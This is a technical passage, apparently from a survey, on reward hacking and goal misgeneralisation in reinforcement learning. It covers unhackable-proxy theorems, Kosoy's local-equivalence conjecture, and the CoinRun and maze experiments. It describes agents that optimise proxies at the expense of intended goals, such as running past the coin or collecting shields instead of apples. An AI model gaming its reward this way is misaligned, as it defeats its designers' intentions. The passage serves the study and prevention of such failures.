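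In the music example, sin θ is about 0.2, so the robot should stop when the proxy improves at less than 20% of its initial rate. Beyond the boundary the rate is 10%, so the rule stops the robot there. Stopping avoids the fall to −8.90 but leaves the robot at −3.96, because the designer still does not know whether music is good or bad. If the intended reward favoured music, stopping would give up nearly half of the achievable value.

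In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall, but it also reduced reward by an average that ranged from about 10% in random environments to 44% in cliff walks. If the designer's bound on θ is too low, the rule may do no better than unrestricted optimisation, while a bound that is too high only makes it stop earlier than necessary.

Readers of the blog post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the paper, questioned whether such a bound is realistic. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the intended utility everywhere, optimising it loses at most 2ε of that utility. In the standard examples, the proxy stops being even roughly right in new circumstances, as when a bounty on dead snakes led people to farm snakes. One of the paper's authors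 replied that the angle gives equal weight to every state and action, so two reward functions may look close in the situations the current policy produces and still be far apart by this measure. To estimate θ, the designer therefore also needs to know about states the current policy rarely visits.

Another reader worried that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. An agent playing the video game Mario that learns to move right will at first fall into the first pit more often, so a reward for falling into pits would also rise at first. To keep that reward from later decreasing, training would have to stop before the agent learned to jump. Someone replied that a bound on the angle can exclude rewards so opposed to the proxy. This is correct, but it makes the rule's usefulness depend on having a tight bound.

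A third commenter doubted that training a language model resembles steepest ascent in visit counts. Many training algorithms adjust action probabilities instead, and in the music example, raising the probability of music by 1 percentage point affects 99 times as many discounted steps as doing the same for cleaning. If we measure distance in action probabilities, the steepest path up the proxy leads almost entirely towards music. The value under the intended reward falls from the first step, and the two reward functions disagree on about 94% of directions instead of 6%. A small angle in visit counts therefore does not guarantee that a small training update will help.

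### Weaker requirements

We can avoid the theorem by considering only a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones. Skalse, Howe and colleagues argued that for any reward function and any finite set containing policies with different visit counts, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the original. Their proof gradually changes the reward function into its opposite. Before the order of any two policies flips, their values must become equal, and the proxy is still unhackable at that point. In the cleaning robot example, we can lower the reward for the kitchen from 1. At 0, the proxy is (1, 1, 0) and cleaning the kitchen no longer changes the proxy reward, while below 0 it reduces that reward.

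*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) shows that this theorem also requires that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. For example, three policies might clean the attic with probabilities of 0%, 50% and 100% and never clean anything else. A reward function can only rank them in increasing order, in decreasing order or all equal, so every non-trivial proxy is either equivalent or hackable. The correction is minor, since most sets of policies meet the condition.

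The finite-set result offers little practical protection. According to Skalse's summary, it holds essentially because a slight change to a reward function can leave it almost the same on a finite set. Training that gradually adjusts action probabilities also passes through stochastic policies, which are outside the set of deterministic ones.

Another option is to relax the definition of hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, because it counts any misranked pair of policies, even if the difference is tiny or training would never find them. They also stress that a hackable pair does not always lead to hacking in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It covers proxies that correlate with the intended reward under a reference policy, and counts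 one as hackable only if its optimal policy earns less of the intended reward than the reference policy does. Suppose the reference robot cleans each room with a probability of 50%, for an average of 1.5 rooms. Optimising (1, 1, 0) always gives at least two clean rooms, so this proxy is not hackable. Optimising (1, 0, 0) may give only a clean attic, so that proxy can be hackable.

### The same result for world models

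The theorem on reward functions assumes agreement on how the environment works. Bhamidipaty and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the reward is correct but the agent plans with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the result of each action. They call two transition models exploitable if some policy has a higher value than another under the first model but a lower value under the second. For example, a route through the corridor might score higher than another route in a simulator that wrongly shows a dry floor, but lower on the real, slippery floor.

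They prove that any two non-trivial, non-equivalent transition models are exploitable on any set of policies containing an open set. The earlier proof does not carry over, because value is not linear in the transition probabilities. Instead, they use the fact that, for a given transition model, value is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. If the steepest upward directions of the two values differ at some policy in the open set, a small step can raise one value and lower the other. If the directions match throughout the open set, the two models must rank all policies the same way, because of the properties of such ratios. This argument also gives the theorem on reward functions as a special case.

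The finite-set guarantee has no counterpart here. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe a task with two states and three policies in which every possible transition model gives the same ranking, so no pair of models can be both unexploitable and non-equivalent.

They do bound the size of the errors. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's next-state probabilities differ from the real ones by at most 0.001 in total variation, which roughly means that the model is wrong about one step in a thousand. If the model and the real environment rank two policies in opposite orders, then by their bound, with γ = 0.9, the gap in value between the policies cannot exceed 0.09 in both, out of a maximum value of 10. With γ = 0.99, the limit rises to 9 out of 100. The same model error can therefore cause misrankings about ten times as large, relative to the maximum value, when the agent plans ten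 times as far ahead.

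## Agreement on histories that begin the same way

A history is the complete sequence of observations and actions in one run of an agent. A utility function, such as the return, assigns a number to a whole history. Two histories can be called close if they share a long beginning. Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) uses this kind of closeness in the one explicit definition of "locally equivalent" utility functions in alignment theory.

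### The definition

Let u and v be two bounded functions on some space. Kosoy calls them locally equivalent if every point of the space has a neighbourhood on which

u(y) = α v(y) + β, with α > 0

for every point y in the neighbourhood. The constants α and β may differ from one neighbourhood to the next. When the points are infinite histories, we can take a neighbourhood of a history to be all the histories that share its first N steps. N can be as large as necessary, as long as it is finite.

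The formula allows only rescaling and shifting because an agent compares expected utilities. As with error-free comparisons, preserving the order of all histories is not enough. For example, squaring utilities between 0 and 1 preserves their order but can change which gambles an agent prefers.

The equation must also hold exactly, because an approximate version would hold for any two of the utility functions Kosoy considers. These functions are computable, meaning a program can calculate the utility of any history to any desired accuracy. The program has to stop after reading finitely many steps, so each function is nearly constant across all histories that share those steps. For example, with γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 50 steps changes the return by at most about 0.05 out of a maximum of 10.

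Potential shaping with a bounded potential satisfies the definition. Over an infinite history it subtracts the potential of the first state, which is the same for all histories that begin the same way. Next-state redistribution generally doesn't satisfy the definition. On the slippery floor, Rewards A and D rank all policies the same way, but A rewards reaching the cheese and D rewards sliding back. If the agent paces between cells 3 and 4 forever without sliding, its return is 0 under both. Some histories that begin the same way later reach the cheese without a slide, so A gives them a positive return and D gives them 0. No α and β fit both cases. Global equivalence averages over the known chances of slipping, while Kosoy's relation compares individual histories.

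### Reading a utility function off a policy

Kosoy introduced the definition to ask whether an observer could work out an agent's utility function from its policy. There are reasons to doubt that an observer could. Mindermann and Armstrong showed in 2018 that a policy does not uniquely determine a planning algorithm and a reward function, and that watching the agent in more environments does not help. An agent that always walks to cell 5 might plan well and want to be there, or it might want to be in cell 1 and plan so badly that it always picks the worst action. Also, for any policy, one can write a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy.

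Kosoy replies that such a utility function is contrived, and that description length can be used to show this. The score of a candidate utility function U is the length of the shortest program for any policy that does at least as well as the observed one under U, minus the length of the shortest program for U itself. The best candidates have the highest scores. If playing chess as well as some agent does takes a million bits, and the rules of chess take ten thousand, then winning at chess scores 990,000. A utility function that rewards making exactly this agent's moves needs about as many bits as the agent's policy, so it scores about 0 or less. Kosoy expects no stable answer for a rock.

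The conjecture covers the most favourable case, an ideal agent whose prior beliefs the observer already knows. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to shorter programs, and updates the weights as it makes observations. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected utility, though no real computer could calculate that utility exactly.

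Even here, Kosoy did not expect a unique answer, because small changes to a few rewards may leave every decision the same. But the rewards in the long run might be determined, and local equivalence was meant to express this. Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, the two functions are locally equivalent. Each set in the invariance partition described earlier would then contain only locally equivalent functions.

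### Changing the value of what the agent never does

The conjecture is false as stated. In the comments on the agenda, a reader observed that making a strange position in Go worth −1.01 instead of −1 should not change the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed and gave a simple counterexample, which starts with a utility function with values between 0 and 1 and an action that the optimal policy does not take. Setting the utility of everything after that action to 0 only makes the action less attractive, so the same policy is still optimal.

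In the corridor with the cheese in cell 5 and a dry floor, the best policy for A steps right from cell 3. Suppose a second utility function agrees with A's return, except that it assigns 0 to every history beginning with a step left. Under A, an agent that steps left and then turns round can still earn 0.729. It earns less if it first paces between cells 2 and 3 for a long time, and nothing if it paces forever. So A's return varies among histories that begin with a step left and the same finite stretch of pacing, however long that stretch is. The second function is 0 on all of these histories, and rescaling a constant function cannot make it vary.

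Kosoy proposed four possible repairs:

- let utility depend on observations only, so that it cannot single out an action;
- allow only instrumental reward functions, which depend on the state of the environment;
- compare the two utility functions only on histories that the policy can produce;
- require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would not take.

Kosoy's 2019 essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes instrumental reward functions, which assign rewards to states of the environment. A state is defined by the observations that would follow from every possible course of action, so two states that no experiment could tell apart must get the same reward. The agent need not see the reward directly. In one example, a robot sorts gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier, but it can find out by experiment. Under an instrumental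 reward function, an agent that steps left and returns to cell 3 is back in the same state, so its later rewards cannot depend on the detour. The essay also considers rewards that depend on both the state and the observed history. These are too flexible for Kosoy's purpose, because for any policy and any prior, some such reward makes that policy optimal.

Comparing utilities only on histories that the policy can produce removes the untaken action from the comparison, but Kosoy doubted that this would be enough for superimitation. In superimitation, which the agenda proposes, an AI receives a person's policy and pursues the same goals much better than the person does. The AI will have to do things the person would not have done, so it needs to know how good those things are. Under the agenda, perfect recovery of the utility function is expected only when the original agent is already optimal,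 so even then the imitator would need some further advantage to do better, such as more observations or faster computing.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) uses the stronger kind of optimality in Kosoy's last proposal, which requires a policy to achieve the best possible value after every history. Kosoy was unsure how to extend this requirement to agents that are less than ideal. The requirement also does not exclude the counterexample by itself. If everything after a step left is worth 0, all continuations are tied, so the original policy is optimal there too. The repair would at least have to rule out ties.

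### One policy, two rates of discounting

Another commenter found a counterexample in which utility depends only on observations. Suppose an agent has two buttons and sees a light that is either green or red. Let k be the number of green lights before the first red one, and let

U₁ = 1 − 2^(−k) and U₂ = 1 − 3^(−k)

Both functions give 1 if the light is green forever. Both are also computable, and both reward a longer initial run of green.

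Now consider histories that begin with a long run of green. If U₁ = αU₂ + β holds near the endless run, then the endless run itself requires 1 = α + β. For a history with exactly n green lights before the first red one, the equation becomes

1 − 2^(−n) = α(1 − 3^(−n)) + β = 1 − α × 3^(−n)

so α must equal (3/2)ⁿ. Every neighbourhood of the endless run contains such histories for all sufficiently large n, and each n requires a different α:

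| Green lights before the first red | Loss under U₁ | Loss under U₂ | Required α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/9 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/243 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/59,049 | 57.7 |

Here the loss is the difference between the utility and its maximum of 1. No single α works, so U₁ and U₂ are not locally equivalent.

To show that they share an optimal policy, the commenter built a prior of the kind AIXI uses. It gives probability 3/4 to a program that starts with green and then shows green whenever the agent presses button 1 and red whenever it presses button 2. All other programs share the remaining 1/4. Suppose the agent has pressed only button 1 and seen n green lights. The first program predicted all of them, so its probability is still at least 3/4.

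If the agent presses button 1 again, the main program extends the run to at least n + 1. Under the other programs, the run might end at n. With a probability of exactly 3/4 for the main program, the expected loss under U₁ is at most

3/4 × 2^(−(n+1)) + 1/4 × 2^(−n) = 5/8 × 2^(−n)

If the agent presses button 2, the main program ends the run at n. Even if the other programs then show green forever, the expected loss is at least 3/4 × 2^(−n), so button 1 is better. Under U₂, the same calculation gives a loss of at most 1/2 × 3^(−n) for button 1 and at least 3/4 × 3^(−n) for button 2. Both gaps widen if the main program has a higher probability. Once the light has turned red, the agent's choices no longer affect the utility. Always pressing button 1 is therefore optimal under both functions.

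U₁ and U₂ can be interpreted as discounted returns. In both, the agent earns a fixed reward for each green light until the first red one, and the return is scaled so that an endless run of green lights is worth 1. The discount factor is 1/2 for U₁ and 1/3 for U₂. The agent with U₁ is more patient, but both agents press the same button, so their behaviour does not reveal how much each cares about the distant future.

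This rules out the proposals to let utility depend only on observations and to compare utilities only on histories the policy can produce. An agent that always presses button 1 can still see a run of any length, because some of the less likely programs turn the light red whatever the agent does.

However, a short program can carry out the policy in this example, so the policy scores low on Kosoy's description-length measure, and the question was about agents with an unlimited score. The commenter suspected that the same problem would arise for such agents but found it hard to construct an example. Kosoy has since added a note to the agenda that the conjecture as stated is false, although other versions might be true. A later update lists progress on several other parts of the agenda, including hidden rewards, but no revised version of this conjecture.

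### When the constants change between groups

Local equivalence neither follows from a shared optimal policy nor guarantees one. Suppose a utility function v gives 0.4 to every history in which the agent first presses button 1 and 0.8 to every history in which it first presses button 2. Let u equal v on the first group and 0.1 × v on the second. Then u gives 0.4 and 0.08, so button 2 is the better first press under v but the worse one under u. The functions are still locally equivalent, because histories that share their first action belong to the same group, and α is constant within each group (1 in the first and 0.1 in the second).

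The reversal does not depend on v being constant within each group. If v ranged from 0.35 to 0.45 in the first group and from 0.75 to 0.85 in the second, every history in the second would still fall below every history in the first. However, the reversal changes the agent's behaviour only if the agent can choose the group. If the groups differed in the first light the agent saw, before it could act, its behaviour would stay the same, because it could not choose between the groups and the rescaling preserves the ranking within each.

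A time limit makes the relation even weaker. Suppose every episode in the corridor ends after at most 20 steps, and the cheese is in cell 1. Histories that share their first 20 steps then all have the same return under A and the same return under B. Setting α = 1 and β to the difference between the two returns satisfies the definition around every history. A and B are therefore locally equivalent, even though one sends the agent left and the other right. By the same argument, any utility function with a fixed time limit is locally equivalent to its own negative. Without the limit, A and B don't satisfy the definition around the history in which the agent paces forever, because the agent could eventually go to either end.

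These reversals are possible because histories fall into separate groups. On a connected space, one that cannot be split into two non-empty open parts, the constants cannot change if v is nowhere locally constant. Suppose two neighbourhoods overlap, with constants α and β on one and α′ and β′ on the other. On the overlap, both equations hold, so

(α − α′) v = β′ − β

The right-hand side is a fixed number, but v varies on the overlap, so α = α′ and β = β′. The constants therefore don't change between nearby points, and on a connected space they are the same everywhere. One function is then a positive rescaling of the other plus a constant, so no ranking can reverse.

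Both conditions are necessary. If v is constant along some stretch, α and β can change there without violating either equation. Suppose v rises from 0 to 1 along a line, stays at 1 for a while, and then falls to 0.5. Let u equal v through the end of the flat stretch and then fall four times as fast, ending at −1. The right-hand end is better than the left-hand end under v but worse under u.

The feasible region of visit counts is connected, because an agent can mix two policies in any proportion. The space of histories is not, since histories with different first actions lie in separate parts of it. The value under a non-trivial reward is also not constant on any small part of the feasible region. Therefore, if the values under two such rewards satisfied Kosoy's equation around every point in the region, the rewards would be globally equivalent. By the theorem of Skalse, Howe and colleagues,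 a single small neighbourhood is enough.

### Every history or only those near training

Kosoy's relation must hold around every history, whereas agreement near training does not require it to hold around histories that resemble nothing in training. If the agent's first observation in the corridor shows where the cheese is, every training history begins with the cheese in cell 5. A and B are identical on all histories that begin this way, so the equation holds around each training history with α = 1 and β = 0. Histories with the cheese in cell 1 differ at the first observation, and the equation does not restrict A or B there.

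The length of a shared beginning is also a poor measure of how similar two situations are. Moving the cheese to cell 4 does no harm to an agent that pursues B, but it changes the first observation, as moving the cheese to cell 1 does, so both histories count as equally far from training. If the agent repeats a training run for a thousand steps and then enters a room it has never seen, the history counts as very close to training, even though the two rewards may disagree about everything in that room.

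## Agreement on environments like those used in training

A designer can also define "close to training" by the environment. A new maze or game level is close if it comes from the same generator as the training levels, or differs from them in only one respect. Researchers often test agents on such levels. An agent can succeed on thousands of them and still have the wrong goal, because they may all share a feature that makes two reward functions agree.

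### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts on the left, must avoid monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

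In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with a randomly placed coin. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that only runs and jumps to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin. They thought the agent's small advantage might come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one recorded run, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

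Langosco and colleagues also placed the coin at random in some training levels. Doing so in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. Their cheese maze required more variety. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around its usual corner, agents became better at finding cheese elsewhere but kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

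The problem can occur even when the rules and the level generator stay the same. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid with monsters. The agent could also pick up shields, and a monster that hit a shielded agent was destroyed along with the shield. In training, episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included the period without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

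### When a failure counts as goal misgeneralisation

Armstrong and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation using two sets of environments and two reward functions, R (the intended reward) and R′. The agent's policy is close to optimal for both reward functions in the training environments, but only for R′ in the test environments.

Any behaviour is optimal under some reward function, so Langosco and colleagues also require the behaviour to look goal-directed. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following a random simple rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. In a 20 × 20 grid, they calculated a 99.99% probability that paths heading for the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 7% for paths that wandered at random after the starting point was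 changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could do the task well with a little extra tuning.

### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned these examples into a general theory. Their agent faces many levels, which can differ in starting states and transition probabilities. It can see which level it is in, and the agent's value is its average return over a given distribution of levels. The setup has two reward functions, a true goal and a proxy goal.

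A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy in that level is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best achievable true value by more than C. In the corridor, Reward A (cheese) is the true goal and Reward B (cell 5) is the proxy:

| Position of the cheese | Best value under A | Value under A of walking right | Type of level |
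|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Non-distinguishing |
| Cell 4 | 1 | 1 | Non-distinguishing |
| Cell 2 | 1 | 0 | C-distinguishing for any C below 1 |
| Cell 1 | 0.9 | 0 | C-distinguishing for any C below 0.9 |

The true goal and the proxy have different roles in these definitions because the definitions concern whether training in a level can penalise an agent for pursuing the proxy. With the cheese in cell 4, every optimal policy for B walks right and eats the cheese on the way, so the level is non-distinguishing. Training there cannot penalise an agent for pursuing B, even though A and B differ in that level. If B were the true goal and A the proxy, the same level would be distinguishing, because an agent that eats the cheese and then paces between cells 3 and 4 forever is optimal for A but earns nothing under B.

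The full name of the second category is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing". It includes "possibly" because a level in this category need not penalise every policy that is optimal for the proxy. For example, if the proxy rewards reaching a corner of a maze but walls cut that corner off, every policy earns 0 under the proxy. All policies are then optimal for the proxy, including those that fetch the cheese and those that ignore it.

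The theory assumes that a fraction α of training levels are C-distinguishing and that this fraction rises to β in deployment. The dangerous case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1, as in CoinRun, where α was 0 in the original training.

### A wrong goal within the training tolerance

If training found an exactly optimal policy, even a tiny α would teach the agent the right behaviour in every distinguishing level that training included. But real training finds only an approximately optimal policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues represent this with a tolerance ε, assuming that training may produce any policy whose average return is within ε of the best.

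The paper's first theorem applies when returns lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, some policy is within the tolerance in training and optimal for the proxy in deployment, but its true value in deployment is more than βC below the best possible.

The proof constructs this policy. In each C-distinguishing level, it follows a proxy-optimal policy that loses more than C under the true goal. In every other level, it follows any proxy-optimal policy. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, by definition, and can lose at most 1 in a distinguishing level, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Therefore

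shortfall in training ≤ α × 1 ≤ ε

shortfall in deployment > β × C

Suppose that the cheese is in cell 1 in a fraction α of training episodes, in cell 5 in the rest, and always in cell 1 in deployment. A policy that always walks right then has the following values under A:

| Episodes with cheese in cell 1 | Training value (best is 0.9) | Shortfall in training | Shortfall in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
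| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.891 | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.8991 | 0.0009 | 0.9 |
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

With a tolerance ε of 0.01, training could produce this policy at a failure rate of 1% but not at 10%. The exact limit is about 1.1%, slightly above ε, because the policy loses only 0.9 per failure, while the theorem allows for a loss of 1.

Training may even favour a policy that pursues the wrong goal over one that pursues the right goal slightly inefficiently. For example, a policy might always fetch the cheese but, in 1% of episodes, first take a step in the wrong direction and have to come back. In those episodes its return drops from 0.9 to 0.729, which lowers its average return by about 0.0017. If the cheese is in cell 1 in 0.1% of training episodes, this policy scores lower than the one that always walks right.

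The theorem proves only that such a policy exists within the tolerance. Whether training finds it depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn, and the theory does not model this.

### Minimising the worst regret

An alternative is to judge a policy by its regret on the worst possible distribution of levels. Minimax regret training minimises this quantity. The average regret over a set of levels is never higher than the regret in the worst of them, so the policy has to do well in every level, however rare.

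The second theorem states that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its value under the true goal is within ε of the best in deployment, whatever α and β are. The proof takes three steps:

1. The deployment distribution is one of those considered in the worst case, so the policy's regret in deployment is at most its worst-case regret.
2. The agent can see which level it is in, so one policy can act optimally in all of them. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0.
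3. The policy's worst-case regret is then at most ε, and so is its regret in deployment.

The proof does not mention the proxy, so the designer doesn't need to know what the proxy is. In the corridor, walking right has a regret of 1 when the cheese is in cell 2, so any tolerance below 1 rules it out. The clumsy cheese-fetcher has a regret below 0.002 wherever the cheese is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of optimal on every possible distribution of levels is within ε of the lowest worst-case regret.

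The guarantee is weaker if the agent cannot see which level it is in. Suppose it cannot see the cheese, which may be in cell 1 or cell 5. Its best worst-case strategy is to pick an end by coin toss, which gives a regret of 0.45 in either case. If the cheese is in cell 5 in every deployment episode, the theorem still guarantees only a regret of at most 0.45 + ε, though walking right would have had none. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem in training. Once the agent reaches the lowest possible bound on regret, the training method selects only levels where the agent cannot reduce regret further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement like the one in that paper, which keeps improving the policy in the remaining levels, could restore the stronger guarantee.

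Maximising the worst-case return instead of minimising the worst-case regret does not work. If some mazes have the cheese walled off, the worst-case return is 0 for every policy, so this objective cannot distinguish between policies. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in the cheese maze, impossible mazes made up about 80% of the training method's stock of levels for most training mixtures, and the agents performed poorly even in ordinary mazes. Minimising worst-case regret avoids this problem because every policy has zero regret in an impossible maze.

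### Maze experiments

They tested the two theorems in three kinds of randomly generated 13 × 13 mazes. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and touching either the cheese or the dish ends the episode. In the third, the agent needs keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Most of its training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is nearly always useful. Its distinguishing mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more than it can use.

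For each maze type, they varied α from 0.001% to 10% and also tried 0% and 100%. They then measured the average return on 256 mostly distinguishing mazes. They compared three training methods:

- Domain randomisation draws levels from the fixed training mixture and maximises average return, which is the situation in the first theorem.
- Prioritised level replay also draws levels from the mixture, but estimates the agent's regret in each one, keeps the 4,096 levels with the highest estimates, and trains only on those.
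- ACCEL does the same and also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls or the starting position but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Both regret-based methods need the best achievable return in a level. One version calculated it exactly by solving the maze. The other used the highest return that any earlier version of the agent achieved there, which is more realistic for tasks that nobody can solve exactly.

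Domain randomisation failed whenever distinguishing levels were rare, but the threshold varied:

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | α at which domain randomisation generalised correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | About 10% |

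The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every environment. Below these thresholds, return on the distinguishing mazes fell, but agents still did well in ordinary mazes and earned high returns under the proxy. Even a perfect agent could not have scored the maximum in the corner maze, because random walls blocked the cheese in about 7% of the distinguishing levels.

Regret-based training needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner maze, all its versions generalised correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret estimates did so in all three mazes at every positive α, down to one level in 100,000. An agent that heads for the corner has almost no regret in ordinary mazes, so the few distinguishing levels stay in the stock and make up a growing share of training. Regret-based training also took more computation, with runs in the two cheese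 mazes lasting about 80 minutes, compared with about 40 for domain randomisation.

More training narrowed the gap only slightly. In the dish maze with α at 0.1%, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps, which fits the first theorem, since longer training should reduce ε. For smaller values of α, domain randomisation still did worse after 1,500 million steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

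Regret-based training still failed in several cases. Each version misgeneralised below some threshold of α, except ACCEL with exact estimates, which failed only at an α of 0. A method that can only store and edit the levels it finds cannot help if no distinguishing level ever appears. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, ACCEL succeeded even at an α of 0, because the designer had in effect supplied the missing variety through the edits.

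The most serious failure was in keys and chests, where ACCEL with the more realistic regret estimates did worse than domain randomisation. In mazes with only three chests, agents rarely earned a high return by chance, so the highest return so far was well below the best achievable. The estimated regret was therefore too low, and the method did not prioritise the levels that mattered. This is worrying for harder tasks, where nobody can compute the best achievable return exactly.

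Agents that performed well on average could also fail in particular cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept a maze the same and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Some agents had blind spots, positions where they failed despite succeeding in most others.

### What the guarantee assumes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state two assumptions behind the minimax guarantee. One is that developers can train in distinguishing levels once the method has identified them, which they consider realistic where a simulator or a learned world model can generate a wide range of situations. If the difference between the goals appears only after deployment, developers have no such levels to train on. For that case, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Nguyen, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) explores letting the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations.

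The other assumption is that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. This holds in the maze experiments, where a program checks whether the agent has reached the cheese, but it may not hold for a learned reward. If the designer has fitted Reward B by mistake, walking right has no regret under it wherever the cheese is, so a search for high regret does not reveal the mistake.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to supply the missing reward information in CoinRun. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, used images from 50 test levels without any reward labels. It produced two candidate reward functions that both fitted the training data, one for reaching the coin and the other for reaching the right-hand end. A person would then choose between them by looking at one typical high-scoring image for each. An agent trained further on the chosen reward got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared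 with 65.42% for an agent that maximised the average of the two candidates. One choice was enough because ACE had already found levels where the candidates differed, but the method depended on access to such levels before the final test.

### When the dynamics change

Levels can also differ in their dynamics, meaning the probabilities of what happens after each action. A reward function that a programmer writes is the same in every level, but one inferred from behaviour may depend on the dynamics of the environment where that behaviour took place.

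Skalse and Abate consider a learner that infers a reward under one transition function and uses it under another. They show that if the two functions differ even in a single state, no amount of data can guarantee that the learned reward has the right optimal policies in the new environment. The result covers the three usual models of a demonstrator, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational behaviour.

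They also prove that the possible error does not shrink as the environments become more similar. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the functions rank all policies the same way and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. In the original environment, all reward functions that fit a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's behaviour are at distance 0 from each other. In the new environment, the worst-case distance among them is 1, no matter how small the change between environments is.

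This happens because of next-state redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action. On the slippery floor, a step right from cell 4 succeeds 80% of the time. Suppose the cheese is in cell 5 and Reward E gives −99 for reaching it and 400 for sliding back. The expected reward for attempting the step is 0.8 × (−99) + 0.2 × 400 = 0.8, the same as under A, so no demonstration on this floor could distinguish E from A.

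Now suppose that the floor dries slightly, and the step succeeds 81% of the time:

| Reward function | For reaching the cheese | For sliding back | Expected reward at 80% | Expected reward at 81% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| E | −99 | 400 | 0.8 | −4.19 |

Under E, the best policy now avoids the step. If the success rate rose to only 80.1%, rewards of −999 and 4,000 would have the same effect. For any change in the floor, however small, some reward function that fits the original behaviour gives that change enough weight to reverse the agent's choice.

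The same calculation shows that the result depends on the size of the rewards. Reward D also fits the behaviour, but a change of one percentage point barely affects it because its rewards are small. If a designer knows that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving 1% of the probability from one outcome to another changes the expected reward of an action by at most 0.01. The error can still add up over a long episode, but it gets smaller as the change in the dynamics gets smaller. Skalse and Abate's theorem assumes no limit on the size of rewards, so it describes the worst function that fits the data. A learning algorithm that favours small or simple rewards might never choose that function, even though it fits the data.

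Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for the discount factor, as long as the agent's actions affect what happens next. A reward inferred with γ = 0.9 may include potential shaping, which no longer cancels if the agent uses γ = 0.89. This leaves an extra reward of 0.01 × Φ(next state) at every step. A potential of 1,000 in cell 4 would therefore give the agent an extra reward of 10 each time it arrived there, and pacing between cells 3 and 4 would yield far more reward than fetching the cheese.

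More varied data can reduce the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 work by Cao and colleagues showing that combining demonstrations from several environments narrows the set of possible rewards. If a Boltzmann-rational expert demonstrates on both the 80% floor and the 81% floor, any redistribution of reward between reaching cell 5 and sliding back has to cancel at both success rates. Only a change of zero does that, so the data rule out both D and E. Because the floors are so similar, though, the learner would need very precise estimates of the expert's behaviour to tell D from A. Very different floors would make this much easier.

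Comparisons between clips can also help, because they show individual outcomes. E gives far more reward to a clip of the agent sliding back than to a clip of it reaching the cheese, and a person who wants the cheese would immediately rank them the other way. Neither kind of data helps if a new environment allows a step that was impossible in all the old ones.

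## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

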